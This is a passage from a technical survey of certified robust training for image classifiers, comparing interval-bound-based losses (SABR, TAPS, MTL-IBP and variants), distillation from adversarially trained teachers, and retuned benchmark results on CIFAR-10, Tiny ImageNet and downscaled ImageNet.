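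The attack matters more at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, replacing the attacked image with the clean one in CC-IBP, a loss closely related to MTL-IBP, reduced certified accuracy from 63.78% to 38.80%, even with α raised to compensate. At 8/255, where α is larger and the loss depends more on the interval bounds, certified accuracy fell only from 35.27% to 33.21%.

CC-IBP (CC for convex combinations) averages the margins before computing the loss, much as CROWN-IBP averages two kinds of bound:

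mᵢ = α · (interval bound on margin i) + (1 − α) · (margin i at the attacked point)

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the IBP and adversarial losses with weights α and 1−α, so its loss is L_IBP^α · L_adv^(1−α). For the same α and attacked point, this loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss.

De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if one parameter can move it continuously, without decreasing, from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. Their three losses and SABR all meet this definition. They argue that covering this range matters more than the form of the loss. This differs from the rationale for SABR and TAPS, which is that a closer estimate of the worst-case loss trains a better network.

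To test the two explanations, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several values of α and estimated each worst-case loss with a complete verifier. The value that gave the closest estimate was often not the best choice. For CC-IBP at ε = 2/255, choosing α by closeness gave 81.93% standard and 61.12% certified accuracy, while choosing it by the sum of the clean and worst-case losses gave 79.95% and 63.70%. SABR's ablation is consistent with this. When Müller and colleagues let the small box extend beyond the permitted region, to images the adversary could not produce, certified accuracy rose slightly, from 61.0% to 61.9%.

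Later work has also used teacher networks, but according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the leading certified training methods still use interval bounds.

### Invalid bounds, valid certificates

None of these losses is guaranteed to be at least as large as the worst-case loss. SABR may place its small box away from the worst point. The attacks in TAPS may miss the worst features. MTL-IBP averages a loss that is too small with one that is too large, so the result can be above or below the worst-case loss.

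The two-layer network from the first section shows both outcomes. Suppose the attack stops at (2, 0), while the true worst point is (1, 0). For SABR with λ = 0.4, the centre moves to (2, 0.4), so the small box spans 1.6 to 2.4 in the first coordinate and 0 to 0.8 in the second. Interval bounds on this box give margins of at least 0.2 and 3.4. The table lists the resulting losses in increasing order.

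| Loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Adversarial, at (2, 0) | 0.318 |
| SABR, λ = 0.01 | 0.324 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | 0.328 |
| True worst case | 0.349 |
| SABR, λ = 0.4 | 0.616 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.834 |
| IBP | 1.349 |

With the small parameters that work best on Tiny ImageNet, both methods underestimate the worst loss here. (TAPS would give the same value as IBP, because a network with one hidden layer is too shallow for the attack to improve on the intervals.)

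The final certificates are still valid because the training loss only affects the weights. Once these are fixed, a verifier computes valid lower bounds on all the margins over the full box for each test image. If the training loss underestimated the worst case, the verifier will certify fewer images, but it will never certify a vulnerable one. Wong and colleagues relied on the same separation between training and verification when they trained with randomly estimated bounds and certified with exact ones.

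The verifier has to be much stronger than before. De Palma and colleagues checked the same networks in three ways: with intervals alone, with the better of intervals and CROWN's linear bounds, and with a complete verifier that splits unstable ReLUs into their two cases. They gave the complete verifier up to 30 minutes per image.

| Certified accuracy | Intervals | Intervals or CROWN | Complete verifier |
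|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (MTL-IBP) | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 (CC-IBP) | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 (CC-IBP) | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, ε = 1/255 (Exp-IBP) | 0.19% | 11.42% | 13.30% |

At the small radii, interval bounds certify almost nothing, even though they were part of the training loss. The methods therefore preserve accuracy but need more computation to verify the network after training, because linear bounds again need a row for every wrong class.

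### Results as first published

The next table gives the Tiny ImageNet results at ε = 1/255 that each group claimed at publication. For IBP, it uses the best result that Müller and colleagues list for any architecture, which is slightly higher than the 17.64% in Shi and colleagues' abstract. CNN7 is a plain network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. MN-BaB and OVAL are complete verifiers, which the groups ran with time limits.

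| Method | Network | Training time | Verifier | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with short warm-up (2021) | best of several | 10 h | intervals | 25.92% | 17.87% |
| SABR (2022) | CNN7 | 57 h | MN-BaB | 28.85% | 20.46% |
| TAPS (2023) | CNN7 | – | MN-BaB | 28.34% | 20.82% |
| STAPS (2023) | CNN7 | 85 h | MN-BaB | 28.98% | 22.16% |
| CC-IBP (2023) | CNN7 | 18 h | OVAL | 38.61% | 26.39% |
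| MTL-IBP (2023) | CNN7 | 18 h | OVAL | 37.56% | 26.09% |
| Exp-IBP (2023) | CNN7 | 13 h | OVAL | 38.71% | 26.18% |

The training times were measured on different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable. Exp-IBP ran on a newer card, on which CC-IBP and MTL-IBP also took about 13 hours. Much of the difference in training time from SABR and STAPS comes from the attack, for which De Palma and colleagues used a single gradient step on Tiny ImageNet, while SABR used eight.

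They also trained on all 1,000 classes of downscaled ImageNet, with the same seven-layer design and 80 epochs. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier networks.

| Training on downscaled ImageNet | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| Fused linear bounds (2020) | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| CC-IBP (2023) | 19.62% | 11.87% |
| MTL-IBP (2023) | 20.15% | 12.13% |
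| Exp-IBP (2023) | 22.73% | 13.30% |

Training took 91 hours for CC-IBP and 98 hours for MTL-IBP on one graphics card. The best certified accuracy before these results was 9.54%, achieved by SortNet, a specialised architecture. Exp-IBP's lead may be partly an artefact of which networks were verified. To save computation, De Palma and colleagues ran the complete verifier only on networks with α of at least 0.05. At the same α, Exp-IBP has a lower loss than MTL-IBP and so depends less on the interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues suspect that the other methods would also have done better with a smaller α.

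The stronger verifiers account for only part of these gains. On Tiny ImageNet, the CC-IBP network reaches 23.58% certified accuracy without the complete verifier, still above the 22.16% that STAPS reached with one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues ran their verifier on a published CROWN-IBP network and raised its certified accuracy from about 54% to 58.2%. But the network's accuracy under attack was only 59.6%, so even a perfect verifier could not have brought its certified accuracy up to SABR's 62.6%.

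De Palma and colleagues trained SABR on Tiny ImageNet with λ = 0.01 instead of 0.4 and a stronger penalty on large weights. It reached 38.68% standard and 25.85% certified accuracy, almost the same as their own losses. Most of the 8.6-point gain in standard accuracy from STAPS to MTL-IBP therefore seems to come from relying far less on the intervals and regularising the weights more, rather than from the new formulas.

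The differences among the three new losses are too small to rank them. Certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 points across four runs of CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of the three on Tiny ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues also chose their settings on the images they used for the final results, which they describe as common practice. This tends to make published figures too high. *CTBENCH* later compared the methods under more uniform tuning, as did Kaulen and colleagues.

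### Whether the number of classes matters

The SABR and MTL-IBP formulas contain nothing designed for many classes. Like ordinary IBP, both compute interval bounds once for the whole network and use the wrong classes only at the last layer. The training times are consistent with this, since CC-IBP took about 4.1 milliseconds per image per epoch on Tiny ImageNet and 3.2 on downscaled ImageNet, which has five times as many classes at the same resolution.

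TAPS is the exception because it needs a separate attack for every wrong class: nine per training image on CIFAR-10, 199 on Tiny ImageNet and 999 on ImageNet. Each attack runs only through the last part of the network, but the number of attacks grows with the number of classes K, a factor that loss fusion had removed. On Tiny ImageNet, STAPS took nearly five times as long to train as MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues reported no results on ImageNet.

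If the methods helped specifically with many classes, their advantage over IBP should be small on CIFAR-10 and large on Tiny ImageNet. The table compares CC-IBP with the best IBP results that De Palma and colleagues list. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, the IBP network is twice as wide as the CC-IBP network.

| Dataset and radius | Classes | α in CC-IBP | Gain in standard accuracy | Gain in certified accuracy |
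|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.8 points | 0.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10 | 0.01 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 200 | 0.01 | 13.2 points | 6.5 points |

The gain in certified accuracy depends far more on the radius than on the number of classes. With ten classes, reducing the radius from 8/255 to 2/255 raises the gain from 0.3 to 7.6 points. Then moving to 200 classes and an even smaller radius changes it by only about a point. The best value of α also depends more on the radius. At a small radius, a complete verifier can prove robustness even when the intervals are loose, so training can rely on them less. At a large radius, it often can't, and the network needs nearly tight intervals.

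The relative gain was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where certified accuracy rose 32% over the IBP result, than on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it rose 14%. The sign restriction on exact interval bounds may be one reason. Extending the argument of Mao and colleagues to a two-layer linear network with d inputs and K outputs leaves K + d − 1 of the K·d signs free. For 12,288 pixel values, that is 10% of the signs with ten outputs and 0.5% with 200. A task with more classes may therefore lose more accuracy when training requires nearly exact intervals, and gain more when training no longer requires them. But this count applies to an idealised network, and a low starting accuracy makes any gain look larger in relative terms.

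On Tiny ImageNet, the CC-IBP network had higher certified accuracy than the wide IBP network because it classified many more images correctly. It had proofs for a smaller share of its correct predictions, 68% compared with 78%, but the gain in accuracy outweighed this. On downscaled ImageNet, with 999 margins to prove, the CC-IBP network had proofs for 61% of its correct predictions. Some of the drop from 68% may be due to the extra classes, but the two CC-IBP networks also differ in α and in their training data. A comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 would have separated these effects better, but none of the papers on SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP reported results on CIFAR-100.

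## Distillation from adversarially trained teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal activations of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and the student usually learns from the ordinary labels as well.

Two methods from 2026 use distillation to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. In both, the teacher is trained only adversarially, so it is accurate but hard to certify. The student has the same architecture but is trained with interval bounds. On Tiny ImageNet, one such teacher classified 47.18% of clean images correctly, compared with 38.61% for the 2023 network trained with CC-IBP, a certified training method.

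*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a February 2026 preprint by De Palma, who was also lead author on the MTL-IBP work, introduced the first method, CC-DIST. CC-DIST trains the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* followed in June with AD-CERT, which trains the student to match the teacher's predictions.

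### Matching features: CC-DIST

Here, a network's features are the activations that enter its last affine layer. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to the teacher's clean features over the whole perturbation box. The largest squared distance between the two over the box is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so CC-DIST mixes an attack with interval bounds, as CC-IBP does for the margins.

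For feature i, let Tᵢ be the teacher's value on the clean image, sᵢ the student's value on the attacked image, and lᵢ and uᵢ the student's interval bounds over the box. The program shrinks the interval towards the attacked value:

l′ᵢ = (1 − α)sᵢ + αlᵢ, u′ᵢ = (1 − α)sᵢ + αuᵢ

The distillation term charges for whichever end lies further from the teacher:

D = Σ max{ (l′ᵢ − Tᵢ)², (u′ᵢ − Tᵢ)² }, with the sum over all features

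and the full loss, apart from a penalty on large weights, is

L = L_CC-IBP + β · D

In all the main experiments, De Palma sets β, the weight of the distillation term, to 5 divided by the number of features. Suppose a feature is 2 in the teacher and 1.5 in the student under attack, with an interval from 0 to 6. With α = 0, the feature adds 0.25 to D, and with α = 1 it adds 16. With α = 0.005, the value used on Tiny ImageNet, it adds 0.258, so the term depends almost entirely on the attacked image.

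CC-IBP and the distillation term share the same α so that both parts of the loss act on the same two vectors, l′ and u′. Because the last layer is affine, the mixed margins in the CC-IBP loss follow exactly from these vectors, with each positive weight multiplying the lower end (l′) and each negative weight the upper end (u′).

Nothing in D depends on the number of classes, but the network needed a wider layer for 1,000 classes. For downscaled ImageNet, De Palma increased the usual seven-layer design's 512 features to 1,024 so that there would be more features than classes.

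### Results on 200 and 1,000 classes

De Palma trained each network six times with distillation and six times without, using the same code. The table gives the means with 95% confidence intervals at ε = 1/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, generally stronger than PGD alone.

| Dataset | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
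| Tiny ImageNet | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 30.00 ± 0.25% | 26.45 ± 0.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CC-DIST | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 32.30 ± 0.07% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 16.75 ± 0.52% | 13.56 ± 0.15% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | CC-DIST | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 18.35 ± 0.69% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |

Distillation added 1.16 points of certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and 0.56 on downscaled ImageNet. The gains are probably real, because the runs were repeated, which is rare in this field. But they may be slightly overstated, because De Palma trained several teachers and kept the one whose student did best on the evaluation images, and the baseline involves no such selection.

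The gain again comes from higher accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the CC-DIST networks made more correct predictions than the CC-IBP networks, and a similar share of each method's correct predictions was certified (63% for CC-DIST and 64% for CC-IBP). On downscaled ImageNet, distillation raised certified accuracy by less than the CC-IBP baseline had already gained since 2023, when its certified accuracy was 11.87%. De Palma had since reduced α from 0.05 to 0.005 and widened the last hidden layer.

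Adding a similar term to SABR and MTL-IBP raised their average certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 0.85 and 0.89 points, though the confidence intervals for SABR overlap. The benefit does not seem to depend on the details of CC-IBP.

The gap in standard accuracy between student and teacher varies widely across datasets. In the first of the six runs, the Tiny ImageNet student was 3.4 points below its teacher (43.78% and 47.18%). On downscaled ImageNet, the student was 12 points below (28.17% and 40.30%). The number of classes can't be the only reason, since on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the gap was 23 points at ε = 8/255.

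De Palma also tried a residual network as the teacher on Tiny ImageNet. It was more accurate than the seven-layer teacher, with a standard accuracy of 50.90%, but its student had a lower certified accuracy (26.09%, compared with 27.40% for the seven-layer teacher's student at the same α). The residual teacher trained for 30 epochs and the seven-layer teacher for 100, so the architecture may not explain the difference.

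The teacher's robustness matters more. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, replacing the adversarially trained teacher with an ordinarily trained one left the student's standard accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its certified accuracy from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP achieved without a teacher.

### Matching predictions: AD-CERT

AD-CERT leaves the features alone and compares probabilities. Let pᵢ be the teacher's probability for class i on the clean image, and qᵢ the student's probability for the same class on the attacked image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

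KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), with the sum over all K classes

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The AD-CERT loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL(p‖q) + α · L_IBP

AD-CERT is the same as MTL-IBP except that it replaces the adversarial loss on the true label with the divergence from the teacher. The interval loss still uses the true label and does not involve the teacher.

The student has to be trained on attacked images, because matching the teacher on clean images does not transfer the teacher's robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tests this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with the interval loss removed. A student trained to match the teacher on clean images reached 89.89% standard accuracy but only 30.72% under AutoAttack. Training the student's predictions on attacked images to match the teacher's predictions on the clean originals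 gave 73.62% under AutoAttack, slightly more than the teacher's 72.41%.

### Why the first term is adversarial training with soft labels

A hard label puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on every other class. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. The proof that the KL term amounts to adversarial training on the teacher's soft labels starts by splitting the logarithm:

KL(p‖q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

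The second sum contains only the teacher's probabilities, so it stays constant during training. The first sum is the cross-entropy of the student's prediction on the attacked image, with p as the label. If p were a hard label, the second sum would be zero and the first would be −log qₜ, the usual adversarial loss.

The two losses also have the same gradient. Write zᵢ for the student's logit for class i. Since log qⱼ = zⱼ − log Σ exp(zₖ), its derivative with respect to zᵢ is 1 − qᵢ when j = i and −qᵢ otherwise. Weighting these derivatives by −pⱼ and adding them up gives

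∂KL/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

because the teacher's probabilities sum to 1. The argument treats the attacked image as fixed, as adversarial training does when it updates the weights.

Suppose there are three classes, with the true class first, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient with respect to the student's logits is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) with soft labels and (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with a hard label. The two gradients point in similar directions, but the soft one vanishes once the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. At that point, the true class's margin over class i is log(pₜ/pᵢ), which is 1.25 for the second class and 1.95 for the third. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so no finite margin minimises it. The AD-CERT paper suggests that finite targets make the loss smoother. This is a plausible explanation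 of the results, but the proof doesn't establish it.

With soft labels, the first term is also no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the student's probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 at the worst point in the box, the worst-case loss would be 0.105 and the KL term 0.171. AD-CERT therefore falls outside De Palma and colleagues' definition of an expressive loss, which must equal the adversarial loss at one end of the range. The certificates remain valid, as with the other mixed losses.

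### AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet

With α = 0.005, the AD-CERT network had 40.06% standard accuracy, 31.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and 28.19% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. This certified accuracy was the highest in the paper's comparison, ahead of 27.88% for CC-DIST and 27.73% for a retuned MTL-IBP network. CC-DIST had higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT, at 43.78%.

The 0.31-point lead is too small to rank the two methods, because it comes from one AD-CERT run and the two papers used different verifiers and time limits. The group repeated its training with different random seeds only on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where three runs averaged 35.78% for AD-CERT and 35.05% for MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP results varied by 0.90 points between runs. The group did not train on downscaled ImageNet.

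For a more direct comparison, the group retrained CC-DIST in its own code, with the same teacher and verifier as AD-CERT. This experiment is the source of the claim that matching predictions improves certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over matching features. The 5.40-point difference is on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and the difference on Tiny ImageNet is 4.11 points. The last column lists the results De Palma obtained with CC-DIST.

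| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT, certified | CC-DIST retrained, certified | Difference | CC-DIST in De Palma's own run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 59.80% | 5.40 points | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% | 34.55% | 1.05 points | 35.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% | 23.57% | 4.11 points | 27.88% |

The large differences mostly reflect CC-DIST doing much worse in the new setup. Compared with De Palma's own figures, AD-CERT leads by 0.60 points in the first row and trails by 0.20 points in the last. All the methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT, apart from one earlier, untuned value on Tiny ImageNet. The group acknowledges that further tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher might narrow the gap. They name the teacher as the main remaining difference from De Palma's setup, but varied it only on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the gap was already small.

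On Tiny ImageNet, the retrained CC-DIST network had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the AD-CERT network (32.66% compared with 30.68%). But for about 9% of the test images, the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier could not prove robustness, compared with 3% for AD-CERT. In this setup, AD-CERT made networks easier to verify, and a stronger verifier might reduce its lead in certified accuracy.

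De Palma found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where matching features gave 64.60% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 and matching predictions gave 63.65%. But the prediction-matching version added a KL term to the full CC-IBP loss and computed it from the mixed margins, whereas AD-CERT replaces the adversarial loss. Whether features or predictions are the better target remains open.

### The cost of a teacher

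Distillation requires training the teacher and running one extra forward pass through it at each step of the student's training. The teacher's output depends only on the clean image, but random crops and flips change that image from epoch to epoch, so the program recomputes the output each time.

Let T be the time for an ordinary training step, F the time for a forward pass and M the number of attack steps. MTL-IBP then takes (M + 2)T per batch and AD-CERT takes (M + 2)T + F. On Tiny ImageNet, M is 1, so the times are 3T and 3T + F. Neither expression contains K, unlike the one for TAPS.

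De Palma measured the times for CC-DIST on one graphics card and estimated the verification times from the first 500 test images.

| Time | Tiny ImageNet, CC-IBP | Tiny ImageNet, CC-DIST | Downscaled ImageNet, CC-IBP | Downscaled ImageNet, CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | – | 9.6 h | – | 30 h |
| Training the certified network | 14.6 h | 15.1 h | 86 h | 90 h |
| Verification | 45 h | 77 h | 217 h | 336 h |

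Distillation itself slowed the student's training by about 4%. With the teacher's training included, total training time rose by 70% on Tiny ImageNet and 40% on downscaled ImageNet. The same teacher can be used for several students, so tuning α doesn't require training a new teacher for each value.

Verification added more hours than the teacher did. Distillation probably leaves more images on which the model withstands attack but is hard to prove robust, and the verifier runs for the full ten minutes on each image where it fails to reach a result.

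AD-CERT took 25 hours to train on Tiny ImageNet and 43 hours to verify, using part of a newer GPU. The training time does not include the teacher's, which came pretrained from the CTBench library.

### Soft labels over 200 classes

A soft label over K classes has K − 1 free numbers, so it can hold more information with Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten. It might show that a photograph of a golden retriever looks somewhat like a Labrador and nothing like a bus, which a hard label can't do. Tiny ImageNet has separate classes for the two breeds, whereas CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs.

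How much information a soft label holds depends on the teacher. If the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class, the soft label is almost a hard one, whatever K is. A teacher that classifies 47% of test images correctly probably spreads its probability more widely than the CIFAR-10 teacher at ε = 2/255, which classifies 89% correctly. But some of that spread is error, and when the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability on a training image, the KL term pulls the student towards the same mistake.

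Neither paper tests whether the number of classes matters. CC-DIST matches features, so its results are little evidence about soft labels. AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy over the retuned MTL-IBP networks was 0.67 and 0.43 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on Tiny ImageNet, so there is no sign of a larger benefit with 200 classes. Its lead in standard accuracy was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, at 4.1 points, but the group had also changed the weight of the interval loss and the size of the attack region there.

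One could test this directly by merging the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes into ten broad groups, keeping the images the same, and comparing the gain from soft labels before and after. A control with the same amount of smoothing but no information about which classes are similar would show whether the teacher's knowledge matters or only the finite margins.

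## Comparisons after retuning: CTBench and Pareto fronts

AD-CERT's half-point lead over MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet means little unless both methods were tuned equally well. Two studies have made such comparisons fairer by retraining the main certified training methods under common conditions. *CTBENCH* (ICML 2025) tuned six methods by hand in one codebase, and Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026) tuned four of them with an automatic search. Together, the two studies raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from the 26.1% first published to 30.7% without a new training method.

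### Why published figures are hard to compare

Training and verifying a certified network can take days, so researchers usually copy the figures for older methods from earlier papers, even when the training and verification settings differ. Shi and colleagues trained their interval network on Tiny ImageNet for 80 epochs and verified it with intervals, while MTL-IBP was trained for 160 epochs and verified with a complete verifier. The published gap of 8.2 points in certified accuracy therefore reflects the longer schedule and stronger verifier as well as the training method. According to *CTBENCH*, published figures are also often the best of three runs.

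The verifier alone can account for much of the difference between two certified accuracies. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best published certified accuracy for IBP was 52.85%, and the retuned IBP network in *CTBENCH* reached 55.99%. The retuned network would have scored 54.22% with intervals as the only verifier, so more than half of the improvement came from better verification.

Most newer methods also have a parameter that trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy, such as α in MTL-IBP or the box size λ in SABR. De Palma and colleagues point out that its best value depends on which verifier will check the network. A paper that reports one network per method shows only one point on each method's trade-off, and when two methods are compared this way, often neither is better on both measures. For example, Kaulen and colleagues trained a SABR network with 42.10% standard and 27.42%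 certified accuracy, and an MTL-IBP network with 39.75% and 30.67%. Which is better depends on how much certified accuracy matters relative to standard accuracy.

### What CTBench standardised

*CTBENCH* trained every method on the same seven-layer network (CNN7), using the weight initialization and warm-up penalties of Shi and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet, training lasted 160 epochs for every method. The first epoch was ordinary training, and ε rose to its full value over the next 80. *CTBENCH* checked every network with the same sequence of verifiers, ending with the complete verifier MN-BaB.

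CTBench also corrected two errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which uses the mean and spread of the current batch. Some programs changed these statistics between running the attack and computing the loss, so the two parts of one training step effectively used different networks. Others split a large batch into pieces to save memory and normalised each piece separately. CTBench sets the statistics once per batch. This allowed every method to include some ordinary loss on clean images, which improved both accuracies by a large margin at small radii.

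It is hard to say how much the corrections contributed, because they also allowed settings that the old code could not use. CTBench separates the effect of the corrections from that of tuning in one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.1%. The same settings in the new code gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.8%.

For tuning, the group tested six strengths for the penalty on large network weights, four proportions of clean loss, and three values of α for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet (0.01, 0.02 and 0.05). For SABR, they mostly kept the published box size and considered only increasing it, so λ stayed at 0.4 on Tiny ImageNet.

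### Smaller leads on Tiny ImageNet

The table shows the results at ε = 1/255, with training times on one Nvidia L4 graphics card. CROWN-IBP uses loss fusion.

| Method | Standard, published | Standard, retuned | Certified, published | Certified, retuned | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92% | 26.77% | 17.87% | 19.82% | 19 h |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62% | 28.44% | 17.93% | 22.14% | 56 h |
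| SABR | 28.85% | 30.58% | 20.46% | 20.96% | 31 h |
| TAPS | 28.34% | 28.64% | 20.82% | 21.58% | 78 h |
| STAPS | 28.98% | 30.63% | 22.16% | 22.31% | 92 h |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% | 35.97% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 42 h |

Every method gained certified accuracy, but the older ones gained the most. CROWN-IBP gained 4.2 points and IBP 2.0, while the four newer methods gained 0.2 to 1.6. The newer methods' leads changed as follows, in points of certified accuracy.

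| Method | Lead over IBP, published | Lead over IBP, retuned | Lead over CROWN-IBP, published | Lead over CROWN-IBP, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| TAPS | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| STAPS | 4.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| MTL-IBP | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 5.6 |

SABR, TAPS and STAPS lost about half of their lead over IBP and nearly all of their lead over CROWN-IBP. Over three training runs, these three methods and CROWN-IBP averaged between 21.1% and 22.0% certified accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points, so their order is uncertain. MTL-IBP was clearly ahead at 27.5% and took less time to train than CROWN-IBP.

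A stronger verifier would not have changed these results much. The six networks' accuracies under attack were only 0.02 to 0.76 points above their certified accuracies, so almost every image without a proof was vulnerable or misclassified.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, none of the six networks had a certificate for 2,350 of the 10,000 test images, and all six had one for 4,311. If the networks' failures had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 35 and 507. Some images seem to be hard for interval-based training, whichever loss it uses.

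The comparison is weakest for SABR. The network that De Palma and colleagues had trained with λ = 0.01 certified 25.85% of the images, nearly 5 points more than the supposedly retuned one. Much of the gap between SABR and MTL-IBP in the table therefore reflects which parameter the group chose to tune.

### Searching for a whole front

Kaulen and colleagues replaced the hand-picked grid with an automatic search and reported a set of results instead of one. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both standard and certified accuracy and better in at least one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks dominate. Along the front, networks with higher certified accuracy always have lower standard accuracy.

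The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from past trials which settings are worth trying next:

1. The program trains ten networks with random settings.
2. It estimates the certified accuracy of each with incomplete verifiers. Intervals go first, then CROWN-IBP's bounds on the images that intervals could not certify, then CROWN on the rest.
3. It fits statistical models (Gaussian processes) that predict both accuracies for untried settings and attach an uncertainty to each prediction.
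4. It picks the settings with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, trains that network and updates the models.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used its budget of 100 trials.

Hypervolume is the area that the front dominates when standard accuracy is on one axis and certified accuracy on the other. A network with 40% standard and 25% certified accuracy covers a rectangle of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. A second network with 35% and 30% adds a strip of 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175. A third with 38% and 24% adds nothing, because the first is better on both accuracies. Maximising this area directs the search towards networks along the whole trade-off, without having to choose in advance how to weigh the two accuracies.

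For each method, the group ran the search with three random seeds, for a total of 300 trials per dataset and radius. The search varied 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of the ramp and the radii for training and attack. The group then used a complete verifier to check the networks on the resulting front, or a selection of them when several were nearly identical.

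On Tiny ImageNet, the search took about 5,400 hours on one Nvidia H100 for the four methods together, and complete verification took another 1,700 hours. Completely verifying all 1,200 trial networks would have been infeasible, so the search had to rely on the faster estimate.

That estimate is imperfect. The group compared how the faster and the complete verifiers ranked the networks on each front, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings agree. On Tiny ImageNet, the correlation was 0.62 for IBP, 0.70 for CROWN-IBP and only 0.39 for SABR. It was 1 for MTL-IBP, but with just two networks to rank. The search may therefore have discarded some SABR networks that a complete verifier would have ranked higher. SABR's front was also still improving late in the search. Its area grew by 9% between the 50th and 100th trials of each run, compared with 1% for MTL-IBP.

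### The fronts on Tiny ImageNet

The table lists the networks at the two ends of each front and one from the middle, with standard accuracy before certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's front has only two networks, which are almost the same.

| Method | Highest standard accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 32.12% / 21.60% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 31.21% / 20.96% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
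| SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 42.10% / 27.42% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | – | 39.75% / 30.67% |

SABR does best when standard accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP does best when certified accuracy matters most. No IBP or CROWN-IBP network is on the combined front of all four methods. A single reported network can represent a method badly. In the SABR row, moving from the middle of the method's front to the left end raises standard accuracy by 0.17 points and lowers certified accuracy by 4.3 points.

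Nearly all of these networks dominate the earlier results for the same method. The MTL-IBP network with 39.80% standard and 30.45% certified accuracy beats the original one by 2.2 and 4.4 points. The SABR network at the right end of the front beats the original result by 11.8 points in standard and 8.4 points in certified accuracy. The gap between the highest certified accuracies of SABR and MTL-IBP shrinks from 6.8 points in *CTBENCH* to 1.8.

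CROWN-IBP's advantage over IBP shrinks from 2.3 points in *CTBENCH* to 0.4 points at the certified end of the Pareto fronts, and IBP does better at the other end. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw when they repeated training with three seeds. Loss fusion made linear bounds computationally feasible with 200 classes, but these results suggest that a well-tuned network trained with IBP does about as well without them.

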